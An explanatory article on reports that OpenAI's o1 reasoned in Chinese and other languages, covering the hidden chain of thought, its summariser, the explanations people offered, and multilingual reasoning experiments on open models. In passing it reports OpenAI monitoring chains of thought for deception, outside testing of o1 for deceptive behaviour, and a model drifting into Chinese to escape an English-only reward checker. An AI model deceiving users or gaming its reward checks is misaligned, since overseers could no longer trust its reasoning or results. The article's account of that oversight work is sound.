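# Why OpenAI's o1 was seen reasoning in Chinese and other languages

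## What users saw in o1, September 2024 to January 2025

OpenAI released o1, a large language model, as a preview on 12 September 2024 and in full on 5 December. It is a reasoning model, which means OpenAI trained it to write out its working at length before it answers. In January 2025, several people who used o1 in English reported that part of this working had appeared in Chinese. Other reports mentioned Persian, and users of the preview had already seen Japanese, French and German. Language mixing is when a model's working includes a language other than that of the question.

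The reports are hard to interpret because users never saw o1's reasoning. They saw a summary of it written by a second model, and either model could have produced a Chinese sentence.

### Tokens, chains of thought and rewards

Language models read and write text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or one or more characters. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the computation on the longer text. The model uses one vocabulary for all languages, so a Chinese character is always a possible next token, though a very unlikely one after an English sentence about triangles. Once a Chinese character appears, more Chinese becomes more likely, because each prediction depends on all the preceding text.

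A reasoning model's chain of thought is the working it writes before its answer. Users had for some time got ordinary models to write such working by asking them to think step by step, and the software developer Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as a specialised extension of that trick. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), that o1 solved on average 74% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition with one attempt at each, against 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. It attributed the improvement to reinforcement learning, which had taught o1 to break hard steps into simpler ones, notice its mistakes and change its approach.

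Reinforcement learning differs from the older way of teaching a model to show its working, in which people write out solutions and the model learns to imitate them. For a question *q*, imitation training raises the probability *p*(*c\**, *a\** | *q*) of the human's working *c\** and answer *a\**, so the model learns to reproduce every token of that working. If the people wrote in English, the model learns to work in English.

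In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts instead of human solutions. It attempts each question many times, writing a chain of thought *c* and a final answer *a* each time, and a program checks the answer. Training raises the expected value of a reward *r*(*a*), which depends only on the final answer and is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets three right, one of them with a Chinese sentence in the middle. In the simplest version of the method, training makes every token in those three attempts more probable, including the Chinese sentence, whether it helped, hurt or made no difference.

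It is uncertain how closely o1's training followed this pattern, because OpenAI said it used large-scale reinforcement learning but did not specify what it rewarded. It may have scored individual steps as well as final answers, a method it had worked on before. A grader scoring the steps could penalize passages in the wrong language.

### A summary in place of the chain of thought

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users. It argued that a hidden chain would let it monitor the model, for example for signs that it was manipulating a user, but only if the model could write freely. OpenAI wrote that it therefore could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the chain, and that it did not want to show customers an unaligned chain. It also cited competitive advantage, which Willison took to mean stopping rivals from training their own models on o1's reasoning. He was unhappy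 with the decision to hide the chain.

The policy may have affected which language o1 reasoned in, though OpenAI did not mention language when describing it. Wanting to read the reasoning in English is a user preference, and if OpenAI kept such preferences out of this part of the training, nothing in that part kept the chain of thought in the language of the question. But OpenAI did shape the reasoning to some extent, since in the same announcement it described teaching o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them.

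ChatGPT users could open and read a reasoning summary, a shortened account of o1's chain of thought. Developers who used the preview through OpenAI's API received no summary and could not see the hidden reasoning tokens, though they paid for them.

The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), the safety report that accompanied the preview, describes the summariser. OpenAI trained it to avoid producing disallowed content, and found that 0.06% of summaries contained disallowed content that the answer did not. OpenAI also looked for passages of training data that the summariser had improperly reproduced, and found none. Neither check shows whether a summary keeps to the language of the chain of thought. OpenAI kept the same summariser when it updated the card in December for the full o1, so any quirk that users noticed in September could still have been present at that launch.

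Outside evaluators could not see o1's chain of thought either. Apollo Research, which tested the model for deceptive behaviour, had to prompt it for short summaries of its reasoning. OpenAI did have access, and for the September system card it had GPT-4o check 102,443 chains of thought for signs of deception. It reported that 811 of them, or 0.79%, were flagged. OpenAI could have counted languages in a similar way, but it gave no such count with this result.

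OpenAI printed a few excerpts from o1's real chains of thought, all in English, though not always ordinary English. In one from the December system card, o1 is working out whether to supply academic references it cannot look up, and writes, "There's no disclaim synergy with real references." The excerpts suggest that o1's raw reasoning could stray some way from normal prose, but they don't show how often it switched to other languages, because OpenAI chose them to illustrate deception.

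### Early sightings, September to November 2024

Doubts about the summariser came up soon after the launch on LessWrong, a forum where AI is a common topic. A user who had played chess against o1-preview reported that the visible thoughts were mostly in German, with some English and French, and full of typos and nonsense. The user suspected a bug connected with payment details. Another participant objected that OpenAI hid the thoughts, but the chess player replied that anyone could expand them and quoted the panel's German label. After someone cited OpenAI's sentence about the model-generated summary, the discussion turned to whether o1 had reasoned in German or the summariser had turned its reasoning into German. One participant guessed the summariser, but nobody settled the question.

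The guess was reasonable. ChatGPT was evidently showing this user a German interface, and a summariser set to write in the interface language would produce German from an English chain. The poor grammar also fits, because the chess player compared the text to the output of a small model trained on little German, and a company has good reason to use a small, cheap model for summaries. Still, this is conjecture, and the report does not include the language the user had written to o1 in.

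The summaries had other problems too. In September 2024, one tester ran the same scoring task ten times on o1-preview and found problems in five of the summaries, including the non-word "iphy" and a mention of "Gary's technical jargon" when the input contained no Gary. Users disagreed about the cause. Some blamed the summariser, partly because the few raw chains of thought that OpenAI had published read smoothly. Others thought the chain was the more likely source, because a summariser may garble its material but seldom inserts something unrelated. Another possible cause was a website fault that leaked pieces of one user's session into another's.

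Two commenters reported language switches under *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* (2024), a November LessWrong post about a competing model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. One recalled seeing Chinese, Japanese and other languages in o1's visible reasoning, usually a whole paragraph at a time, and found that the passages made sense in context once translated. The other saw such switches in o1-preview "all the time", and occasionally French. The comments are undated, but the second refers to o1-preview in the present tense, so it may date from the weeks before the full o1 came out. Neither commenter said what questions or tasks they had given the model.

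A foreign-language paragraph that fits the surrounding text is unlikely to be random noise or part of another user's session. But the summariser may have condensed an English passage correctly and written the result in the wrong language. DeepSeek displayed its model's actual chain of thought, which ruled out this explanation for that model. A commenter in the same discussion roughly estimated that Chinese characters appeared in 10–20% of its chains, mostly as a word or short phrase in place of the English equivalent. Users couldn't calculate a comparable figure for o1 because its chains were hidden.

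### The reports of January 2025

On 5 January 2025 an X user called Nero asked, "why is my gpt o1 thinking in chinese, lol". Nero tagged the OpenAI and ChatGPT accounts and got no reply. Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT’s Algorithm ‘Think’ in Chinese?* later quoted the post.

Rishab Jain gave more detail in a post on 9 January. Jain was using o1 pro, a more expensive version that spends more computation on each answer, and asked why it had "randomly" begun thinking in Chinese. Jain added that the conversation was already five or more messages long and that no part of it was in Chinese. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the user had introduced Chinese earlier, but not others, such as an account setting. The wording of the post doesn't indicate what the task was. Jain guessed that training data had influenced the model.

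TechSpot reproduced Jain's post and quoted a Reddit user for whom o1 had "randomly started thinking in Chinese halfway through". It reported that the visible reasoning typically began in English, moved into Chinese, Persian or another language, and ended with an answer in English. If that description is right, it counts against the explanation that suited the German chess game, because a summariser that follows the interface language should write the whole summary in that language. A switch partway through fits better with a change in the chain of thought itself, though a summariser that processed the chain in pieces could also have used the wrong language for one of them.

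The press reports are vaguer about languages and tasks than one would like. Gizmodo mentioned both Mandarin and Cantonese but printed no example, and the two are often hard to tell apart in formal writing. According to TechSpot, the switches occurred on everything from simple counting to complex problems. Ted Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had a different impression. He wrote on 9 January that the newest models often went into Chinese in the middle of *hard* reasoning, and he was speaking of several companies' models, not of o1 alone. (His explanation belongs with the others that researchers offered that month.)

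o1 was not the only reasoning model reported to switch languages. In a post titled *FEEDBACK* on Google's developer forum, a user in France complained that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental reasoning model, tended to switch from English to German or French mid-output, although the user's computer and software were all set to English.

None of these posts reports how often o1 switched languages, and the rate can't be estimated from them because people do not post screenshots of o1 reasoning in English about an English question. People post what startles them, so Chinese may have made up a larger share of the reports than of the language mixing itself. Chinese characters are hard to miss in Latin-script text, while a line of French may pass without comment, and English may be the least likely to be noticed. In *ChatGPT showing lines of reasoning before the answers*, a thread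 on OpenAI's forum, a user asked a question in Portuguese and saw the reasoning appear in English, but asked only whether the reasoning should have been visible. It is unclear which model produced it.

The reports are equally weak evidence of whether switching languages made o1's answers better or worse. A user who saw Chinese and then a correct answer could not know what o1 would have answered had it stayed in English. Comparing many runs of the same question, with and without a switch, would have helped only a little, because a difficult stretch of reasoning might cause both the switch and the error. A proper test has to control the language of the chain of thought, which o1's users could not even read. Luca Soldaini, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, complained more broadly to the press that observations of this kind on a deployed system are "impossible to back up due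 to how opaque these models are".

OpenAI could have settled at least whether the Chinese came from o1 or from the summariser by looking at the chains of thought behind a few of these conversations. Gizmodo asked the company for comment and received no immediate explanation, and TechSpot found no official statement. OpenAI does not seem to have addressed the o1 reports directly since then. It has withdrawn o1-preview and o1-mini, the smaller model launched alongside it, from its API and marked o1 as deprecated, so outsiders have little chance of reproducing what users saw.

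## The explanations offered in January 2025

The people who tried to explain o1's use of Chinese in January 2025 had no more access to its chain of thought than its users did. Their proposed explanations involved the experts who write training material, public datasets, the relative efficiency of writing in different languages, and the way language models handle text in general. They all assumed that the Chinese came from o1 itself and not from the summariser.

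### Expert labelling in China

Ted Xiao of Google DeepMind suspected that o1's reasoning in Chinese came from the people who produce training data for AI companies. In a post reproduced by TechSpot, he wrote that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic buy PhD-level reasoning data in science, mathematics and coding from outside labelling firms, and that "many of these data providers are based in China" because of cost and the supply of experts.

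Data labelling used to mean simple work, such as marking whether a picture showed a car or a carrot. Reuters' *If your AI seems smarter, it's thanks to smarter human trainers* (2024) reported that by the time o1 came out, AI companies were hiring doctors, scientists and accountants to do it. Semafor's *Inside Turing, the company gathering human data for every major AI company* describes how Turing, a staffing firm that supplies OpenAI, produces this data. A chemist, for example, writes a question about a molecule, answers it, and asks a follow-up, perhaps ten times over. The client then trains its model on thousands of these exchanges. The Information's *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?* reported that OpenAI had paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer doctoral-level questions for its reasoning models, with each question taking about two hours.

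Xiao was therefore right that AI companies buy expert reasoning. A model trained to imitate a Chinese solution to a hard integral becomes more likely to use Chinese on other hard integrals. Outcome-based reinforcement learning could then leave this habit in place, because it scores only the final answer. This would make Chinese especially likely on expert-level problems, which matches Xiao's impression that models switched during hard reasoning but fits less well with TechSpot's report of switches during simple counting. If Xiao's explanation is right, models whose makers use suppliers in other countries should also drift into those countries' languages.

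Xiao's explanation requires some Chinese text in the data, because a model learns to imitate the language of the text, whatever the writer's native language. A mathematician in Shanghai who writes solutions in English teaches the model to work in English, perhaps with a few Chinese turns of phrase. The one sample question that The Information printed, about laboratory methods for studying gene regulation, is in English. OpenAI may have ordered some solutions in Chinese to improve the model's Chinese, or experts may have left Chinese notes in otherwise English work or pasted in passages from Chinese textbooks. In the remarks TechSpot quoted, Xiao doesn't say how Chinese text entered the data.

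Persian is even harder to explain this way, since suppliers in China would be unlikely to produce it. A defender of Xiao could reply that suppliers recruit all over the world. Reuters reported that Invisible Tech, which works for OpenAI, had 5,000 specialists in over 100 countries, and that AI companies increasingly wanted trainers across dozens of languages. But if a labeller somewhere can account for any language, then the suppliers' location, which was the distinctive part of Xiao's explanation, no longer explains why so many users saw Chinese.

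Press reports on OpenAI's suppliers don't point to China either. Reuters reported that Invisible had over 1,000 contractors working for OpenAI, and named Scale AI as another supplier. By June 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025), OpenAI was leaving Scale and relying more on newer firms such as Mercor. Semafor reported that OpenAI had about 1,000 contractors in Latin America and Eastern Europe, 40% of whom were producing programming data, according to a summary in Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI reportedly hiring 1K outsourced contractors*. This list is far from complete, and firms that recruit globally may well hire people in China.

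*Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025) gives a stronger reason for doubt. It studied data labelling in China from 2019 to early 2024, at eleven sites and in 192 interviews, and concluded that the American and Chinese industries are largely separate. Informants at major AI companies said that Chinese data rules had created "double walls", which keep foreign data out and domestic data in. An American company that sent problems to a Chinese labelling firm and wanted solutions back would have to get through both. However, the study mostly observed modestly paid work for Chinese companies, much of it by vocational students and middle-aged women in inland provinces. It doesn't rule out a few hundred mathematicians selling solutions through an American platform, which would be a different kind of trade, and its findings don't apply to Chinese-speaking experts who live outside China.

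OpenAI's description of o1's data is too general to settle the matter. In the system card, OpenAI lists public data, including web pages and open-source datasets; non-public data from partners, such as paywalled content and specialised archives; and custom datasets developed in-house. The list doesn't mention labellers or languages, and it covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Xiao was talking about the problems and solutions OpenAI used afterwards to teach o1 to reason, which the card doesn't describe.

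The quality of the Chinese might offer a clue, since solutions written by Chinese experts should read naturally. One LessWrong commenter found unnatural phrasing in a chain of thought circulating at the time. The model had written 等待一下 for "wait a moment", apparently a word-for-word rendering of the English, where a Chinese speaker would normally write 等一下. The commenter thought it about as likely as not that the developers had trained the model on a large amount of machine-translated English reasoning. Another participant thought the phrasing could be explained without translated training data, and suggested that the model was imitating English reasoning as literally as it could.

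But that passage came from QwQ, not o1. QwQ is a reasoning model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in November 2024, and Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, thought OpenAI's work on o1 had clearly inspired it. The Decoder's *Alibaba's QwQ model takes on OpenAI o1 with enhanced reasoning capabilities* noted that language switching was a known limitation of QwQ. The commenter vaguely remembered o1's Chinese as more grammatical, which would fit Xiao's explanation, but had trouble finding examples. Even good examples would not have settled the question, because the summariser wrote the text that users saw.

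### Chinese material in open datasets

Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. On 10 January he asked whether the cause might be that closed companies use open-source AI, including open datasets, a field "currently dominated by Chinese players".

In Delangue's explanation, the model would again pick up Chinese by imitation, but OpenAI would not have to pay anyone in China. For example, a Chinese university might publish a collection of solved mathematics problems, and OpenAI might add it to the training data. The model would then learn that solutions of this kind are often in Chinese. The restrictions that Wu and colleagues describe are no obstacle once a dataset is online. Delangue's idea would also be easier to check than Xiao's, because if OpenAI disclosed which open datasets it used, anyone could download them and count the languages in them.

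The system card supports Delangue on one point. In it, OpenAI states that it trained o1 on open-source datasets and that reasoning data was a key component of the public material, but it doesn't name the datasets.

It is less clear whether Chinese groups dominated the field early enough to explain o1's use of Chinese. Willison (2025) judged at the end of July 2025 that the best open models now came from Chinese laboratories, and said this had become undeniable that month. That was more than ten months after the release of o1-preview, and he was describing models, whereas Delangue's example was datasets. QwQ and DeepSeek's first reasoning model appeared two months after o1-preview, so their published reasoning cannot explain the Chinese that users also reported in o1-preview. This timing objection would not apply to older collections of Chinese exam questions.

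Gizmodo offered a simpler version as the obvious answer, that OpenAI had probably trained o1 on a lot of Chinese text. Every explanation requires some Chinese in the training data, since a model that had never seen Chinese could not write it. But o1 had presumably seen plenty of Spanish too, and far more English than either. Delangue's explanation can account for a switch in the middle of an English conversation only if Chinese is unusually common in the kind of text that o1's reasoning resembles. Persian is still hard to explain this way, because Chinese leadership in open datasets would not add Persian to them.

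### Shorter reasoning in Chinese

Gizmodo reported that Rohan Paul, an AI engineer, thought the most probable explanation was that certain languages "might offer tokenization efficiencies or easier mappings for specific problem types". The tokenization claim, the more definite of the two, means that o1 switches to Chinese because the same reasoning takes fewer tokens in Chinese.

Tiezhen Wang, a software engineer at Hugging Face, compared o1 to a bilingual person. Wang prefers to do mathematics in Chinese "because each digit is just one syllable", but switches to English for topics such as unconscious bias, having first learned about them in English.

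The number 77 has five syllables in English and three in Chinese, which matters to someone who mutters numbers while calculating. A language model produces tokens rather than sounds, and it can write the numeral 77 in a sentence in either language. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the average length of a token in English as about four characters, and the length varies with the language. Chinese text looks compact on the page, but it doesn't necessarily use fewer tokens.

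OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), published when the model launched, gives the same short greeting in 20 languages. It compares how many tokens each version takes with GPT-4o's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and with the older tokenizer it replaced. The newer counts also apply to o1, because o1 and GPT-4o use the same encoding, o200k_base, according to a copy of OpenAI's tokenizer code on the site of the genetics project GeneNetwork.

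| Language of the greeting | Tokens, older tokenizer | Tokens, GPT-4o and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 39 | 23 |
| English | 27 | 24 |
| Chinese | 34 | 24 |
| Japanese | 37 | 26 |
| French | 31 | 28 |
| German | 34 | 29 |
| Persian | 61 | 32 |

The English greeting has 82 characters, counting spaces and punctuation, and the Chinese one has 34, but both take 24 tokens. The Chinese greeting is longer when read aloud, with 29 syllables to the English greeting's 24.

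Persian takes a third more tokens than English, so a model that was saving tokens would have avoided it. Japanese, French and German, which users of o1-preview reported, also take more tokens than English. Russian is the only one of the 20 languages that takes fewer, partly because its version of the greeting is worded more briefly, and neither TechSpot nor Gizmodo mentions Russian. One greeting is a tiny sample, and a Chinese proof may be terser than Chinese small talk. A token saving is therefore possible but unproven for Chinese, and looks unlikely for Persian.

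Even if reasoning in Chinese does save tokens, the saving would need some way to influence training. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct answer after 500 tokens of reasoning gets the same reward as one after 5,000. A length limit could make shorter reasoning more likely to be rewarded. According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, o1-preview could write about 32,768 tokens at most, including its hidden reasoning. Suppose OpenAI set a similar limit during training, and a hard problem takes 34,000 tokens to solve in English but 5% fewer, or 32,300, in Chinese. The English attempts would hit the limit before reaching an answer and get no reward. Some Chinese attempts would finish with a correct answer and be rewarded, so training would make Chinese more likely on similar problems. This would only require a few attempts to drift into Chinese by chance, without the model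 comparing the two languages or preferring one.

This would explain switches on very long problems but not on simple counting. OpenAI could also have penalised long reasoning, which would favour shorter reasoning at least slightly on every problem, but its launch documents for o1 mention no such penalty. OpenAI reported there that o1's performance consistently improved the longer it spent thinking, which is a reason to expect that it would not discourage long reasoning. Each additional token gives the model another round of computation, so shortening the chain of thought may make it worse.

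The second half of Paul's suggestion, that using Chinese might lead to "more optimized computation paths" for certain problems, avoids this difficulty. If so, o1 would get more of those problems right in Chinese, and outcome-based training rewards right answers. But this is much vaguer than a claim about tokens, and the remarks in Gizmodo include no example of a problem that a model solves more easily in Chinese.

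Wang's example of unconscious bias has little to do with efficiency. Wang thinks about that subject in English because he learned about it mainly in English, and TechSpot took the point to be that o1 had formed similar associations in training. This explanation also depends on the training data, but it predicts that the language should follow the topic. The comparison with Wang is limited, because a model's web training data covers most subjects in many languages, and probably most often in English.

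### "It's all just text to it"

Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, questioned whether o1 was choosing a language. He said a model doesn't know what language is or that languages differ: "It's all just text to it."

Nothing in the model's shared vocabulary marks tokens as English or Chinese, so the model can switch languages without a command or a change of mode.

The much stronger claim that languages are interchangeable to the model is hard to believe, because a model that predicts text well must have learned that English words usually follow English words. The vocabulary doesn't separate languages, but the model learns to do so in training. If o1 had treated all languages alike, it would have mixed them constantly, in its answers as well as its reasoning. According to TechSpot, however, users who saw Chinese in the reasoning still got their answers in English.

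The weaker claim explains how a switch can happen, but not why o1 switched at one point rather than another, or why users reported Chinese more than Spanish. Guzdial's view is compatible with those of Xiao, Delangue and Paul, and it can explain the choice of language only when combined with something like one of theirs.

Raj Mehta, an online commentator quoted by Gizmodo, wrote that o1 works in a shared latent space, meaning the internal patterns of numbers that a model computes between reading text and writing it, and that the concepts there are "abstract, not tied to specific languages". On this view, the English word "triangle" and the Chinese 三角形 produce much the same internal pattern. The model works with that pattern and only afterwards turns the result into a word, usually in the language of the surrounding text. A switch would then express the right idea in an unexpected language,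 so the foreign passage should continue the argument. One LessWrong commenter recalled that o1's foreign-language paragraphs did make sense in context once translated.

Mehta added that o1 might reason in whichever language "maps most efficiently to the problem at hand". This is hard to reconcile with the first idea, because if concepts are entirely independent of language, no language should suit a problem better than another, except perhaps by taking fewer tokens. Both views could be true if languages share only part of their internal patterns, but finding out how large a part would take experiments on models whose internals researchers can inspect.

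Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI doubted that outsiders could back up any such observation about a deployed model, and he took the episode as an argument for transparency about how companies build AI systems. Checking each explanation for o1 requires different information, none of which OpenAI published with the model. Xiao's requires the text that OpenAI bought from its suppliers, and Delangue's requires the names of the open datasets. Paul's requires the reward and any length limit used in training, and Mehta's requires the model's internal computations. Experiments on open models can show that a mechanism is able to produce language mixing, but they can't show that it did so in o1.

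## What experiments on open models showed, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model that it rated about level with o1 in mathematics. DeepSeek could read every chain of thought its model wrote, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the language mixing that the company saw during training and tried to stop.

### R1-Zero and the language consistency reward

Before R1, DeepSeek trained an experimental model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with a base model that had only learned to predict text, and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. R1-Zero was rewarded for a correct final answer and for putting its working and answer between the right markers. Neither reward depended on language. During training, its accuracy on the mathematics competition that OpenAI had used to test o1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its chains of thought were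 hard to read and sometimes combined English with Chinese. DeepSeek attributed the mixing to the base model's training on "multiple languages, especially English and Chinese".

R1-Zero shows that a model can mix languages without imitating solutions bought from Chinese experts. Ted Xiao suspected that o1 had imitated such solutions, but R1-Zero fits better with Gizmodo's simpler guess that a lot of Chinese training text is enough. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, though, and its base model was probably stronger in Chinese than OpenAI's.

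The French company Mistral offers a closer parallel to o1. *Magistral* (2025) describes how it built a reasoning model from its own earlier models, without imitating the output of anyone else's reasoning model. The training problems covered mathematics and programming and were apparently in English. In preliminary experiments without language constraints, Mistral often saw outputs that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. It found them coherent but gave no count. This suggests that a model can mix in Chinese without having a Chinese developer. It does not rule out Clément Delangue's explanation, because Mistral's earlier models could have learned from Chinese open datasets.

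For R1, DeepSeek added a language consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

A chain of 1,000 words with 950 in English would earn 0.95 on an English question, on top of the other rewards. DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Without the reward, the model's language consistency gradually declined. With it, consistency held steady, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly.

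The slight drop in coding performance is weak evidence that mixing languages helps a model reason, and later experiments had conflicting results on whether preventing it hurts performance. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), adherence to the target language fell to 8.7% without a language reward and stayed at 99.8% with one, while accuracy was about 60% either way. But in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), a language reward reduced the gains from training on Ukrainian arithmetic.

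### How rewarding correct answers can spread mixing

DeepSeek's training method has the model answer each question 16 times and compares the answers' rewards. Each answer gets an advantage, *A* = (*r* − mean) ÷ standard deviation, where *r* is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable and those in answers with a negative advantage less probable.

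Suppose that in a group of eight answers, two mix languages and are both correct, while six are monolingual and three of those are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.625) ÷ 0.484, or about +0.77, and each wrong one about −1.29. The mixed answers average +0.77 and the monolingual ones −0.26, so training favours mixing on this question even though the reward does not depend on language.

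With so few answers, that could easily be luck. Mixing will spread steadily only if mixed answers are correct more often over many questions, though the mixing need not be the cause. For example, a model might switch languages most often in long chains of thought, which also give it more room to catch mistakes.

A language consistency reward weakens this effect but doesn't necessarily reverse it. Suppose the two mixed answers in the example are 90% English and the others are entirely English. With DeepSeek's language reward added, a correct English answer has an advantage of +0.86, compared with +0.64 for a mixed one. But the English answers still average −0.21, because half of them are wrong.

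*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* shows the process in real training. In one run, a small Llama model from Meta was trained on school arithmetic in Ukrainian. Between roughly the 100th and 250th training steps, its reasoning changed from Ukrainian to English and its accuracy jumped. By the end, 0.3% of its words were Ukrainian, and its accuracy had risen 17 points to 71%. A small Qwen model from Alibaba wrote 94% of its words in Korean when it trained on easy problems, but 14.5% when the training included harder ones. According to the paper, as in the worked example, attempts that drifted into English succeeded more often, so training reinforced them.

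This is good evidence that outcome-based reinforcement learning can change the language a model reasons in. However, both models drifted towards English, while o1's users reported it switching away from English. A model that is already reasoning in its strongest language should have less to gain from switching.

Mixing did spread on English questions in a small experiment by Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), reported in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. As a model with 1.5 billion parameters went through reinforcement learning, the share of its responses that mixed English and Chinese rose from 25% to 100% across the versions they examined. At first the mixed responses scored higher than the monolingual ones, as the worked example requires. By step 1,200 they scored lower (0.56 against 0.61), but mixing kept increasing, so the advantage of mixed responses can't be the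 whole explanation. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 64 responses per version.

A badly designed reward can also push a model into Chinese. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026), a Qwen model trained on English-only medical questions ended up giving 64.4% of its answers in Chinese. An automatic checker penalised answers that contradicted the medical evidence, but it worked in English, so Chinese answers were less likely to be penalised. Retraining with an instruction to answer in English removed the Chinese. Unlike this model, o1 kept its answers in English, but a similar flaw in whatever OpenAI used to score o1's reasoning could have had a similar effect there. None of the explanations offered in January 2025 included this possibility.

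### English questions rarely trigger switching

Li and colleagues also compared models from different stages of training on 500 mathematics problems, each in an English and a Chinese version. They counted the problems on which a model switched between the two languages at least once, ignoring formulas.

| Model | Main training after text prediction | Switched, Chinese questions | Switched, English questions |
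|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 14.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | imitation and human preferences | 8.8% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | outcome-based reinforcement learning | 77.4% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B (later version) | outcome-based reinforcement learning | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | imitation and human preferences | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| R1-Zero | outcome-based reinforcement learning | 10.9% | 0% |
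| R1 | the same, with a language consistency reward | 27.1% | 0% |

Li and colleagues concluded that outcome-based reinforcement learning is the stage that triggers language mixing, but called this preliminary because the models also differ in other ways. QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages on more than three-quarters of the Chinese questions and on about three of the 500 English ones. In one English case, very similar to what o1's users described, it worked through a puzzle about imaginary coins, wrote 一致的结果是6 Trinkets ("the consistent result is 6 Trinkets"), and carried on in English.

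The R1-Zero row conflicts with DeepSeek's account, in which R1-Zero mixed languages and R1 was the remedy. Li and colleagues suspected that the conflict came from their use of greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. A Chinese character with a 1% chance of following an English word will never appear under greedy decoding, but it will sometimes appear under random sampling, which draws tokens according to their probabilities. DeepSeek avoided greedy decoding in its own evaluations because it made long outputs more repetitive and results less stable. The near-zero rates for English questions may therefore understate how often a chatbot that samples its tokens would mix languages.

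Sampling doesn't remove the gap, though. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) sampled from about a dozen models on questions in 15 languages. They identified the language of each line of reasoning and calculated the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each language's share. Entropy is zero when all the reasoning is in one language and rises as the languages become more numerous and more evenly mixed. On logic puzzles, R1 scored 0.02 for English questions, 0.08 for Chinese ones and 0.48 for French ones. The measure still gives zero to reasoning wholly in English about a Japanese question, and it can miss a single Chinese word in an English line. One LessWrong commenter had mostly seen switches of that second kind in DeepSeek's earlier model.

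In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) found the same pattern when they assembled CORE, a collection of about 7,000 reasoning traces from 15 models in 18 languages. They left English questions out of their measurements of switching because those questions don't usually cause it.

Developers still try to stop models from switching languages on English questions. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes a penalty for using non-English tokens in the reasoning or answer when the prompt is entirely in English. Such a response scores 10 points below the worst one in its batch. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 also has a language consistency reward meant to suppress switching.

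Low rates are compatible with the reports about o1 because ChatGPT has so many users. Even if o1 had switched languages on only one English question in 200, many users would have seen it and could have posted screenshots. But most of these experiments explain why models switch from another language into English, which is common, and an explanation for o1 has to account for the rare switch out of English.

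### Hard questions, Persian and imitation

Xiao had the impression that models switched to Chinese during hard reasoning, and Wang and colleagues found that language mixing did increase with difficulty. For one model, entropy averaged over all the question languages rose from 0.11 on elementary mathematics to 0.39 on college mathematics. It was also higher in science and mathematics than in the humanities. This pattern doesn't favour Xiao's explanation over the reward mechanism, because both predict it. In the Korean experiment, the reward mechanism had a stronger effect when the problems were harder.

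The model in that example was Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's output. This training raised its average entropy on the logic puzzles from 0.07 to 0.23. The increase supports one part of Xiao's and Delangue's explanations, that a model can pick up language mixing from the reasoning it learns to copy. But on English questions, the entropy rose only from 0.00 to 0.01.

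Given puzzles in Arabic, the same model wrote reasoning that mixed Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. The January explanations had trouble accounting for Persian. Persian uses a form of the Arabic script, which may make it easier for a model working in Arabic to switch to Persian. The program that identified the languages may also have mistaken some Arabic lines for Persian. Neither possibility does much to explain why Persian would appear in a conversation in English.

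Mixing also occurred outside Chinese models and their imitators. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which a user in France had complained about, had the highest entropy of the ten models that Wang and colleagues compared on science and mathematics subjects.

### Whether switching improves the answers

Experiments on open models can also test Rohan Paul's suggestion that some problems are easier in Chinese. Li and colleagues tested the effect of mixing languages by blocking all English words while QwQ-32B-Preview answered Chinese questions. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on the 500 mathematics problems but rose on 118 fill-in questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. Li and colleagues thought the model was better at Gaokao problems in Chinese, because it had probably been trained on most such problems in Chinese, and that switching to English hurt it there. They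 also warned that blocking tokens may itself hurt performance.

The researchers then changed one language switch at a time, either blocking a switch the model was about to make or forcing one where it was undecided, and compared the final answers. o1's users could not make this controlled comparison. On the Gaokao problems, about 76% of the switches did not affect whether the answer was correct. About 14% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 10% did the reverse, so the model is not especially good at choosing useful switches.

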